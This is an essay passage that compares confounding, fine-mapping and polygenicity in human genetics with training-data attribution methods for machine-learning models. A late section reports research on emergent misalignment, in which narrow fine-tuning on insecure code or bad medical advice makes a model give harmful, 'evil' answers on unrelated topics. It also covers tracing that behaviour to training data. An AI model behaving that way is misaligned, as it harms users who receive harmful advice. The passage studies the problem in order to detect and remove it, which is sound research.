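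LD score regression is meant to measure the confounding. A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with its neighbours. If a trait is highly polygenic, variants with higher LD scores tend to have larger test statistics because they reflect more of their neighbours' effects. Stratification, in theory, raises all the statistics equally. The researcher therefore regresses the test statistics on the LD scores, using the slope to estimate the polygenic signal and the amount by which the intercept exceeds one to estimate the confounding.

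This measures the total confounding but doesn't identify the variants responsible. The theory also partly fails. Berg and colleagues found that frequency differences between populations are larger where LD scores are high, even between UK Biobank participants who identify as Irish and those who identify as white British. They think this happens because natural selection removes harmful mutations along with the harmless variants near them, which strengthens random drift in those regions. Some of the stratification can therefore add to the slope and be mistaken for real signal.

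Family studies avoid the problem by design. Each parent passes on one of two copies at random, so which sibling gets an allele has nothing to do with ancestry or diet. The regression uses differences between siblings:

difference in trait = β × (difference in allele count) + residual

Subtracting one sibling's values from the other's removes the effect of anything they share, including ancestry and household habits. The estimates are less precise, though, because sibling samples are smaller and siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. Berg and colleagues had about 35,000 siblings from UK Biobank, a tenth of the number in their main British sample. The estimates can also be wrong if siblings influence each other, for example if one teaches the other a skill. Even when the design is sound, faulty code can produce wrong results, as happened in the height dispute.

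### Education, fluid intelligence and birthplace

Stratification can inflate estimates of heritability as well as of individual effects. Wainschtein and colleagues' sequencing study accounted for most of the heritability estimated from families for 34 traits. They tested how much their results depended on controls for ancestry and place. They adjusted for 240 principal components from common and rare variants, then grouped participants by birthplace into 10 to 100 clusters.

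Most traits changed little, but education and fluid intelligence (a short reasoning test) changed a lot. Gusev, in The Infinitesimal, gives these ranges for the two traits together:

| Controls for ancestry and place | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|
| None | 48 to 61% |
| Genetic ancestry | 40 to 43% |
| Genetic ancestry and broad birthplace clusters | 38 to 40% |
| Genetic ancestry and finer birthplace clusters | 32 to 34% |

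With the strictest controls, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of education at 34.7% and of fluid intelligence at 32.8%. The same controls hardly changed the estimate for height, which stayed at about 71%. Shared ancestry was therefore a problem when researchers compared average height scores across Europe, but not when they estimated the heritability of height within Britain.

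The further drop after the birthplace controls means that even 240 components had not captured all the local structure. But the controls may also have removed some real genetic effect, which would happen if parents with genes that favour education tend to move to certain towns. Gusev accepts that nobody knows whether 100 clusters correct too little or too much.

Sibling comparisons could settle this, but the estimates so far are imprecise. Gusev cites an analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs that estimated the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. This estimate is compatible with values from zero to about 26%, which suggests that 35% is still too high, though the samples differ.

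### Why random subsets avoid the problem

A linear datamodel is protected from confounding in the same way as a family study, because each model trains on a random subset of the examples. Suppose half of the runs used faulty hardware that lowered every margin by 1. Each training image would still be in about half of the faulty runs and half of the sound ones, so the fault would add noise to the images' estimated effects but wouldn't bias them. The researcher wouldn't need to know about the fault, just as a geneticist comparing siblings doesn't need to know the family's diet.

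Ilyas and colleagues drew their subsets image by image, which makes the randomisation even cleaner than in families, where parents pass on long stretches of chromosome whole. The confounding that Berg and colleagues found in GIANT therefore has no counterpart in a properly run datamodel. Similar confounding could arise if someone broke the randomisation, for example by training every model that includes a certain website with a newer version of the software.

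### Families of public models

Researchers can save compute by comparing existing large language models to find which data the better ones were trained on, instead of training new models. But existing models come in families that share data, starting parameters and training recipes, so shared ancestry can create false associations, as it can in an ordinary GWAS.

Suppose one developer includes a cooking forum in the training data for all its models and also uses an unusually good training method, while another developer does neither. The models trained on the forum score higher in mathematics, although the forum data does not improve their scores. Adding ten more models from each developer would make the correlation more statistically significant but no more informative, because there are only two independent cases, one per developer.

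*PhyloLM*, the method that borrows "genes" and "alleles" to draw family trees of models, shows how strong this family structure is. Its genes are unfinished pieces of text, and its alleles are the ways models continue them. Each model continues each of 128 pieces of text 32 times, and the method compares the first four characters of each continuation. Two models count as close relatives if they give the same continuations with similar probabilities.

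The project covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the method reconstructed the known family tree from their outputs alone. It also grouped most models by developer and version. However, it placed the OPT and Pythia families close to one of the Falcon models. All of these models were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Shared data can therefore make models from different developers look related.

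*PhyloLM* also used these similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks, this time controlling for family. The researchers fitted the prediction on all families but one and tested it on the one left out. The correlation between predicted and real scores averaged 0.68. Within single families, it was 0.64, so the predictions did not succeed merely because some families are better than others. But models in the same family can differ in size as well as in data, and the method is not meant to identify which training data caused a good score.

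Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, come closer to doing that. They estimate that fitting a datamodel for a hard language benchmark could cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so they instead used 90 public models, a setting they call observational. Because developers often keep their training data secret, the researchers measured how well each model predicts text from 9,841 websites, and treated a low loss on a site as a stand-in for having trained on such text.

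For each site, they compared every pair of models:

score of a site = sum over all pairs of (+1 or −1, for which model did better on the benchmark) × (difference in the models' ranks at predicting the site's text)

A site scores highly if the models that predict its text well also tend to do well on the benchmark. To choose training data, Thrush and colleagues start with the highest-scoring site and work down the list until they have enough text. They also train a simple classifier to pick out similar individual pages.

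They then tested the selection by training new models with 160 million parameters. Across eight benchmarks, their method had an average rank of 1.75 among seven methods, compared with 3.75 for unselected data. Only a hand-designed filter with extra manual language selection did better, at 1.375. In later preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method's advantage over the others generally grew with model size, but it gave no benefit on data that had already been heavily filtered.

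The main text of Thrush and colleagues' paper describes no adjustment for model family. They tested how well losses predict benchmark rankings by holding out a fifth of the models at a time, so a held-out model could have close relatives among the rest. Their statistical model also assumes that the other influences on a benchmark score are unrelated to the losses. The cooking forum example violates this assumption because the developer's good training recipe raises the mathematics scores of its models, which also predict the forum's text unusually well.

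The training experiments are good evidence that the selected data are useful as a whole, but they don't show that any particular website's score is justified. Barton and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine, where a confounded genetic predictor may be good enough for deciding who needs more frequent check-ups but isn't good enough for explaining why people differ.

A researcher could borrow two corrections from genetics: fit a mixed model that uses the similarities from *PhyloLM* in place of genetic relatedness, or compare only language models within the same family. However, if every model in one family saw the cooking forum and no model in the other did, controlling for family leaves nothing to compare. The nearest equivalent of a sibling study is to train two models with the same recipe and change only the data.

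### Data order and training stage

Stratification can also arise within one training run if a researcher compares checkpoints. Suppose a developer holds back mathematics text until the last tenth of training, when the learning rate is also falling. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a model's loss whatever text it is training on, so a researcher who attributes each improvement to the latest data will overestimate the effect of the mathematics text. The training stage corresponds to the environment, and the kind of text to the allele.

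Shuffling the data separately for each run would break this link, because every example would sometimes come early and sometimes late. Without shuffling, a researcher could limit comparisons to examples from the same stage, but this can't separate the effects of two kinds of text that never appear in the same stage.

Whether the stage is a confounder depends on the question. An example that arrives late may have more effect on the final model because less training follows to overwrite it. Someone explaining that model should count this extra effect as part of the example's influence, but someone choosing data for the next model should exclude it, because the example may arrive at a different time.

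### A single model has no population

An influence function avoids stratification for a different reason. It describes a single trained model, so it doesn't compare models that might also differ in other ways. Its estimate may be inaccurate, but the error can't arise because the models trained on a particular example came from a better developer.

The Bayesian method of Kreer and colleagues does use a population of parameter settings, and it resembles correlating losses with benchmark scores across public models. But it samples those settings from a distribution defined by the training loss, and for such a distribution the covariance gives the effect of slightly reweighting an example. That result doesn't apply to 90 public models that developers built for their own reasons.

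Confounding can still occur if researchers compare influence scores across documents, in which case the documents are the population. Suppose code has more influence than news articles on a model's answers to reasoning questions. If the code files are also longer, the difference may come from their length rather than their content. To check, researchers would need to compare code and news of similar length.

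## Can the cause be told apart from what occurs with it?

Sibling comparisons and random training subsets remove confounding between populations, but they can't separate a cause from something that always occurs with it. A harmless variant can be inherited with a harmful one nearby on the same chromosome for many generations, even within a single family. Similarly, a training document adds its topic, style and facts to the training set together. The top-ranked item may therefore merely occur alongside the cause.

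### Why the top variant is often a neighbour

A new mutation appears on one copy of a chromosome, alongside the alleles that copy already carries. Each generation, paired chromosomes swap segments, which soon separates alleles that are far apart but can leave close ones together for many generations. The resulting association between alleles is called linkage disequilibrium, and geneticists usually report it as r², the squared correlation between the alleles at two positions.

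GWAS depends on this correlation. As *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* (2015) explains, a few hundred thousand "tagging" variants capture enough of the common variation to identify the relevant regions, so researchers can use cheap arrays on very large samples. But the variant with the strongest association is more likely to be correlated with the cause than to be the cause.

Suppose one allele raises blood pressure and a harmless allele nearby has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Among 2,000 chromosomes, 975 might carry both alleles, 975 neither, 25 only the harmful one and 25 only the harmless one. Only the 50 chromosomes that carry one allele without the other provide evidence about which allele raises blood pressure.

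The strength of an association is its Z score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a variant needs a Z score of about 5.5 to pass the GWAS threshold. If the harmful allele has an expected Z score of 6, the harmless one has an expected score of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the two errors also have a correlation of 0.95, so the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32. The expected difference is only 0.3, so the harmless allele has the higher score about 17% of the time.

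With ten such neighbours, correlated with one another only through the harmful allele, the harmful allele would rank first only about one time in six. Four times as many participants would double the Z scores, and any one neighbour would then outrank the harmful allele only 3% of the time. But if two variants have a correlation of exactly 1, researchers cannot tell them apart using a sample from that population, however large.

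In *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci*, van de Bunt, Cortes and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of 20,000 people in which one known variant caused a disease. The simulations used real patterns of linkage disequilibrium. The table gives results for data like those from a typical GWAS. The odds ratio is the factor by which each copy of the allele multiplies the odds of disease.

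| Frequency of the harmful allele | Odds ratio | How often the top variant is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 70% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 27% |
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.4% |

With complete sequence data, the first figure rose to 79% and the last did not change. Odds ratios near 1.1 are typical of GWAS findings, so the top variant is often a poor guess at the cause.

### Fine-mapping

Fine-mapping gives every variant in a region a probability of being the cause. The standard method assumes that the region contains exactly one cause and compares how well each variant would explain the data. In a large study, the support for a variant is roughly proportional to e^(Z²/2), so small differences in Z matter a lot. For three variants with invented scores, the calculation is:

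| Variant | Z score | Support relative to A | Probability of being the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1 | 85.0% |
| B | 5.7 | 0.173 | 14.7% |
| C | 5.0 | 0.004 | 0.3% |

The researcher then forms a credible set by adding variants from the top of the list until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Here the set contains A and B, which reflects the uncertainty better than naming A alone.

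In the simulations by van de Bunt and colleagues, the median 95% credible set contained a single variant when the allele was common and its effect strong. When the allele had a frequency of 10% and an odds ratio of 1.2, the median set contained 15. In the weakest setting, 95% of the sets had more than 500 variants, so fine-mapping barely narrowed the candidates. A simpler approach is to keep every variant strongly correlated with the top one. This often gives a shorter but less reliable list. In the middle setting, 24% of the lists made with a cut-off of r² above 0.9 did not contain the causal variant.

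The stated probabilities can also be wrong. *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping* (Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace, 2020) showed that credible sets are usually larger than they need to be, because researchers fine-map only the regions where the association is already strong. In one simulated example, a 90% credible set of eight variants had about a 97% chance of containing the cause, and four variants would have been enough for 90%. Weak studies can produce sets that are too small. Assuming a single cause is another weakness. When van de Bunt and colleagues put two causes in a region, only 5% of regions gave a set of fewer than ten variants that included both.

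Studying people of different ancestry can tell apart variants that more data from the same population would not. Two variants that nearly always occur together in Europeans may occur separately in West Africans. In the middle setting, replacing half of the simulated Europeans with people of Yoruba ancestry raised the chance that the top variant was the cause from 27% to 46%. This works only if the same variant is the cause in both groups.

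### The obesity variants in *FTO*

The strongest common genetic association with obesity is in a gene called *FTO*. *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues, 2015) describes a region of about 47,000 DNA letters with 89 common variants, all strongly correlated with one another in Europeans. None of them changes a protein. Earlier studies had proposed several target genes, in tissues ranging from the brain to the pancreas.

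Claussnitzer and colleagues needed evidence other than association because their eventual candidate, rs1421085, is perfectly correlated with the top GWAS variant in several populations. They chose it because it disrupts a DNA sequence shared by many species. The protein ARID5B normally binds there and keeps a genetic switch off. In people with the risk allele, the switch stays on in the cells that develop into fat cells and doubles the activity of two other genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, up to about 1.2 million letters away. The cells then tend to store energy instead of burning it as heat.

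The best evidence came from Claussnitzer and colleagues, who took fat cells from a patient with the risk allele and changed that one letter, rs1421085, to the other version. The activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* fell, and the cells' heat production rose sevenfold. Editing can change one variant without changing the others inherited together with it, so it can test whether that variant is the cause, which no GWAS of those populations could do.

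In this case, the top variant was probably not the cause, and the gene that contained it was probably not the main target. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* (2022), whose subtitle says the nearest gene "is often wrong", notes that studies of gene activity found no link between these variants and *FTO*. But the matter isn't fully settled. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* (2021) notes that researchers have implicated several variants, and brain tissue as well as fat. *Polymorphisms of Fat Mass and Obesity-Associated Gene* (2023) describes an experiment on edited neurons in which the risk version of rs1421085 and a neighbouring variant were associated with 20 to 30% less *FTO* activity. *FTO* may therefore have some role, at least in the brain.

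### Loosely measured traits

Linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to tell which variant is responsible. A vague definition of the trait is a different problem, because the variant may be a real cause of something other than what the researchers meant to study.

The standard example is depression. A full diagnosis takes time, so many large studies rely on one or two questions, such as whether a person has ever seen a doctor about nerves, anxiety or depression. Geneticists call this minimal phenotyping. Cai, Revez and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal phenotyping yields genome-wide association signals of low specificity for major depression*, compared several definitions within UK Biobank:

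| Definition of depression | Heritability from measured variants |
|---|---|
| Self-reported diagnosis | 11% |
| Sought medical help | 13 to 14% |
| Met the full diagnostic criteria | 26% |
| Met them in more than one episode | 32% |

Simulations by Cai and colleagues suggest that depression is less heritable under loose definitions because these count healthy people, and people with other conditions, as depressed. The researchers reject the explanation that loose definitions include milder cases. Under the standard model, people become ill when their total risk passes a threshold, and lowering that threshold would not reduce heritability.

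The GWAS of people who had sought help found 27 locations, more than the GWAS for any other definition of depression, mainly because it had the largest sample. Ten of the 27 also had a detectable effect on strictly defined depression. But all ten also affected neuroticism, smoking, schizophrenia, and help-seeking among people who had neither of the two core symptoms of depression. They are probably real risk locations for mental ill health in general, and so of limited use for finding biology specific to depression. The other 17 may still affect strictly defined depression, since the sample for that definition was much smaller and could have missed their effects.

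The case for measuring a trait loosely is that it finds more associations. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* (2018) compared three definitions of depression and found 14 associated variants with the broadest but only one with the strictest. Of 17 variants across all three definitions, 16 had an effect in the same direction in data from 23andMe. The 23andMe study also relied on self-reports, so this agreement confirms the associations but doesn't show that they are specific to depression. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* (2023) argues that most locations found through minimal phenotyping are unlikely to be risk locations for major depression. Researchers may not have to choose between a large sample and a precise trait. *Phenotype integration improves power and preserves specificity in biobank-based genetic studies* (Dahl, Thompson and colleagues,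 2023) reports that combining several measures can increase the number of findings without losing specificity.

### Bundled properties and duplicate documents

In training data, the closest match to linked variants is a set of properties that occur in the same documents. Suppose a chatbot keeps adding warnings to its cooking advice, and the most influential documents are government pages on food safety, which are full of warnings and written in a formal style. If 975 of 2,000 documents have both properties, 975 have neither, 25 have only the warnings and 25 have only the formal style, the correlation is again 0.95. Even with an accurate score for every document, only the 50 documents with one property but not the other could be used to tell whether the warnings or the formality matter.

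Training on random subsets of the data doesn't separate properties that occur together in a document, because each document is included or left out whole. To separate them, the researcher needs to either find more documents that have one property without the other, much as geneticists use people of different ancestry, or rewrite documents to change one property at a time.

Near-duplicate documents look like another match for linked variants, but they behave differently. Suppose that two documents, A and B, state the same fact, and that a model learns the fact if it trains on either:

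| Training set includes | Model states the fact |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

When each model trains on a random half of the data, all four rows are equally common, and whether a model trained on A doesn't predict whether it trained on B. A linear datamodel can therefore separate their effects, and it estimates each at 0.5. If A and B were linked like neighbouring variants, almost every model would be in the first or last row, and nobody could tell which document mattered.

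The problem arises when the researcher starts from the full training set, where the two documents mask each other. As with the interchangeable husky photos, removing either document alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both eliminates the behaviour.

Masking gets much worse with more copies. If any one of N documents is enough, a document matters only when all the others are absent. When each document enters the training set with probability p, its average effect is therefore (1 − p)^(N−1):

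| Interchangeable documents | Subsets of 10% | Subsets of 50% | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

In this simple model, a researcher who expects many duplicates should train on small subsets. Real models may need more than one document to learn a fact, in which case models trained on very small subsets would not learn it.

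The two problems also need opposite treatment. For near-duplicates, the researcher should group the documents and measure what happens when the whole group is missing. Bundled properties should be kept separate, because grouping them would hide which one matters. A credible set in genetics is a group of variants of which usually one is causal, whereas the model could have learned the fact from any document in a group of duplicates.

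The distinction depends on how the researcher draws the subsets. If the researcher included or excluded whole websites, for example, all the pages on a site, including any duplicates, would be kept or dropped together.

### Filtering out a property and retraining

To test whether attribution methods find the right property, a researcher has to know which training data the model learned it from. For this purpose, in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models. One model in each pair was trained on the whole corpus, and the other on the same corpus without any sentence that a filter recognised as having a certain property. The researchers kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential by the attribution methods had the property.

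The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large collection of facts. Each grammar test was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one. The subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, including the boy and the injury, and leaves mainly the grammar.

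| Property | Best share of the top ten that had it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives, such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in models trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in models trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These results are for the largest models and the best of three attribution methods. Many of the other sentences contained part of the pattern, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that they were irrelevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive but links "boy" with a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself".

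The best result, 86%, also needs care because it is for the one pattern that the larger models could still mostly handle after filtering. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some examples and that the pattern is easy to learn. On the other three patterns, filtering reduced the larger models' performance to chance or below.

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues looked more closely at the top ten sentences from K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, in the models trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France for "Paris is the capital of France", while 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. This scaling stops long or unusual documents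 from dominating, but it can also bias the results toward short fragments.

The experiment can't show that the 66% are errors. To remove a fact, the filter deleted every sentence that mentioned both names. It also deleted sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare in the corpus. For facts about rarer names, the retraining therefore removed two possible causes together, and it doesn't show which kind of sentence the model had learned the fact from. Training a third model without the sentences that mention both names, but with all the others, would separate the two causes.

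The filtering also had little overall effect on factual accuracy, which fell by only about three or four percentage points on facts with enough support in the training data. Among the Wikipedia facts, only 261 answers changed from right to wrong. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these changes may be due to randomness in training.

### Keyword search as a baseline

BM25 is a standard keyword search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model. Like the rule of assuming the nearest gene is the cause, it is a simple baseline that a more complicated method should beat.

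Attribution methods don't always beat BM25. For reflexives, all ten of BM25's top sentences had the property, compared with three in ten for the best attribution method. BM25 probably did so well because the test sentences differ in a single word, such as "himself". It was about as good as the best attribution method on word order in questions, and worse on the rest. For facts, subtracting the wrong answer puts BM25 at a disadvantage because it leaves only the name of the correct answer to search for.

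*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that BM25 beat gradient-based methods on two earlier benchmarks and lost to them on a third. The benchmarks differed in so many ways that nobody could tell why the results conflicted.

BM25 may outscore an attribution method for two reasons. The attribution method may have missed the documents the model learned from, or the model may have learned from documents that share few words with the query. In the second case, keyword search would score well for finding documents the model did not learn from. Only a test in which the researcher controls where the knowledge comes from can distinguish these explanations.

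### Many copies of an invented fact

Yu and colleagues built such a test, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. These facts can't have been in the model's earlier training data, so it must have learned them from the documents that state them. The questions had a format that none of those documents used.

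They then varied one feature of the training data at a time, including the number of differently worded documents per fact. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall, the share of those documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked.

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods never did well. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents in the same format as the questions but about an irrelevant function. These reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero at every number of documents. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

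Yu and colleagues blame the failures mainly on dilution. Only a few word fragments in a document state the fact, and a score averaged over the whole document buries them among the rest. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a word fragment the probability p, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The negative log-odds is −log(p/(1 − p)). A fragment that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if it states the fact.

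Masking probably contributes too. Fifty documents about one fact make the model more confident than one would, which shrinks (1 − p) for all of them. Their small gradients correctly reflect that no single document is necessary any more, but also make the whole group hard to find.

Yu and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, and they scored each document only by its highest-scoring fragments. The table shows recall for plain gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

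| Loss | All fragments | Top ten fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across the six methods that allowed both changes, average recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Standard TRAK was not among them because it does not score fragments separately.

Scoring fragments resembles fine-mapping because it narrows a document down to the part that seems to matter. But a fragment's score does not measure the effect of deleting it, because the model's internal signals at each position also carry information about the preceding text. The score also does not come with a probability, as a credible set does.

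The new scores also measure something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect. They identify all 50 documents that teach the fact, even though removing any one of them would probably make no difference. This is useful for someone who wants to remove the fact completely. Yu and colleagues tested this on an older benchmark of real facts by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. The table shows how much accuracy fell at the largest number of deletions, so larger figures are better.

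| Method | Standard scores | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient similarity | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

Here nearly all the benefit came from the new loss. Keeping only the top ten fragments raised or lowered the results by at most six points, so the relevant information was probably less concentrated than in the invented documents. It is also hard to choose how many fragments to keep without knowing the right answers, and the tests covered only answers one fragment long.

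### Measuring a trait instead of an answer

A single query is often an imprecise measure of the behaviour a researcher cares about. If a chatbot gives violent advice, the loss on that answer reflects its violence, but also its vocabulary, topic and sentence length. Training documents that match the answer in any of these ways can rank highly, just as a genome-wide study that measures depression with a vague question picks up variants associated with neuroticism.

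Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a more specific measure. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil" intent. Kowal and colleagues use the strength of the activation along that direction as the behaviour measure, in place of the loss on the answer:

f = v · a

Here v is the direction for the trait and a is the list of activations at one layer of the network. The rest of the influence function stays the same.

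In one of their examples, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. They grouped the training data by theme and compared the themes that each method ranked as most influential. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest. Concept Influence ranked criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression highest, and nearly all of that influence came from the harmful half of the training data.

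Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Each of four datasets was half harmful and half benign. They removed the examples ranked as having the most influence on the "evil" trait, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers. They also trained only on the top examples. On all four datasets, choosing examples with Concept Influence changed the ratings more than choosing them with ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1%. Training only on a highly ranked subset raised it to about 10%, according to a summary of *Concept Influence* by FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers work.

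On real chat data the advantage was less clear. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2 to 3% are toxic, and tried to keep the model safe without making it less useful. The best results came from an even simpler method, which scores each example by how strongly it activates the trait direction, without using gradients. Training on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest produced a model as useful as one trained on all the data, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. The method was also about 20 times faster. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful data looked nothing like the trait, as with wrong answers to maths problems, and in those cases using gradients was worth the extra computation.

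These tests show that a better measure can help a researcher choose which data to remove, but not that the "evil" direction measures only evil. It might also respond to gloomy subjects or an aggressive tone, and examples with those properties would then rank highly too. The check that Cai and colleagues used for depression would work here. A researcher would test whether the top-ranked examples have just as much influence on gloominess or rudeness in harmless answers.

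## Does a behaviour come from few examples or very many?

Fine-mapping and better behaviour measures are most useful when a behaviour has only a few causes. If a hundred thousand documents each contribute a little, even a perfectly accurate list of the strongest hundred can leave out most of what produced the behaviour. Geneticists first looked for a few genes per trait, but found that there were usually thousands.

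### From single genes to 12,000 variants

In the early twentieth century, followers of Gregor Mendel studied traits that come in distinct types and depend on single genes. Their opponents, the biometricians, objected that traits such as height vary smoothly. The 2024 review *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* credits R. A. Fisher with settling the dispute in 1918. He showed that a trait varies smoothly if many genes each add a small effect, even though each gene is inherited in discrete units.

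Suppose height depends on 100 variants, each with an allele that has a frequency of 50% and adds 1 cm per copy. The total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. With 10,000 variants that each add 0.1 cm, the standard deviation is exactly the same. Measuring people's heights therefore can't reveal how many genes are involved, and the number stayed uncertain for most of the century.

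Early studies of height pointed to 6 to 12 genes, according to *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*. The first three GWAS of height together had more than 50,000 participants and found 54 locations. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* notes that most of these locations had not previously been linked to height, and that the known biology of the genes there often gave no reason to suspect them.

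The list kept growing with the sample. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, pooled 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and compared the result with smaller studies:

| Participants (maximum) | Variants found | Share of the genome near them |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
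| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5.3 million | 12,111 | 21.6% |

This dependence on very many variants with tiny effects is called polygenicity. Height is unusually easy to measure, so other traits may take longer to map. Yengo and colleagues estimate that mapping other traits as completely as they mapped height would require about 35 million participants for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index.

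### Halving the effect quadruples the sample

A variant's expected Z score is approximately:

Z = β × √(2p(1 − p)n) / σ

Here β is the effect per copy, p the allele's frequency, n the number of participants and σ the trait's standard deviation. Z grows only with the square root of n, so an effect half as large needs four times as many participants to give the same Z.

A variant has an even chance of passing the GWAS threshold when its expected Z² is about 30. For the invented height variants, with p at 50% and σ at 7 cm, that gives:

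| Effect per copy | Share of the variation in height | Participants needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.2 cm | 0.04% | 75,000 |
| 0.1 cm | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| 0.05 cm | 0.0025% | 1.2 million |

A study of 3,000 people would find about half of the variants that affect a trait if there were 100 of them, and almost certainly none if there were 10,000. We should therefore expect a small study to find nothing when a trait is highly polygenic, so an empty result isn't evidence that genes don't matter.

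The same rule holds for training examples, with retrained models in place of people. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images contributed equally to a margin and nothing else affected it, each would account for 0.002% of the variation. With a threshold suited to 50,000 tests (Z² of about 24), testing the images one at a time would take 1.2 million models for an even chance of detecting any particular image. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the training set. Fitting a linear datamodel can take fewer models because it estimates the effects of all the images together, which removes much of the variation due to the other images.

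### The omnigenic model

In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain such extreme polygenicity. They distinguish core genes, which affect a trait directly, from peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing the activity of other genes. Cells regulate their genes through densely connected networks, so almost any gene that is active in a relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes. There are so many peripheral genes that together they account for most of the heritability.

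A simpler explanation is that a disease such as diabetes results from several processes, each with its own genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later paper from the omnigenic model's proponents, argues that this doesn't explain why so many variants are involved unless the processes are themselves highly polygenic. Even the level of urate in the blood, a fairly simple molecular trait, can depend on a huge number of variants. But the study also found recognisable core genes and pathways for its traits, on top of the polygenic background.

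*Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports that critics say the model oversimplifies complex traits and that researchers shouldn't look only for core genes. The review also lists studies that used the model successfully to find disease genes. Another proposal is that peripheral genes act by changing the general state of a cell, such as how fast it divides, rather than through core genes.

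The height study is evidence against the most extreme version of the model, in which every part of the genome matters. In people of European ancestry, the 21% of the genome near the 12,111 variants accounts for essentially all the heritability measured from common variants. The regions around a matched random set of variants account for only about 27%. Independent associations also cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. But the 21% is made up of 7,209 separate segments, so thousands of genes could still affect height, and a weaker version of the model could be right.

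*A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* raises the question of what it means to call a variant causal when its effect is this small. Each of the 12,111 variants may well affect height, or be close to one that does, but any one of them explains almost none of the difference in height between people.

### The data attribution hypothesis

Neural networks resemble the omnigenic picture in that nearly every training example has some effect on every behaviour, because it changes parameters that the model uses for everything else. For the answer "Paris", the core would be the documents that name the capital of France, and the periphery would be the rest of the French and English text that taught the model to read the question. Whether the answer comes from few examples or very many depends on how much of the total effect comes from the core.

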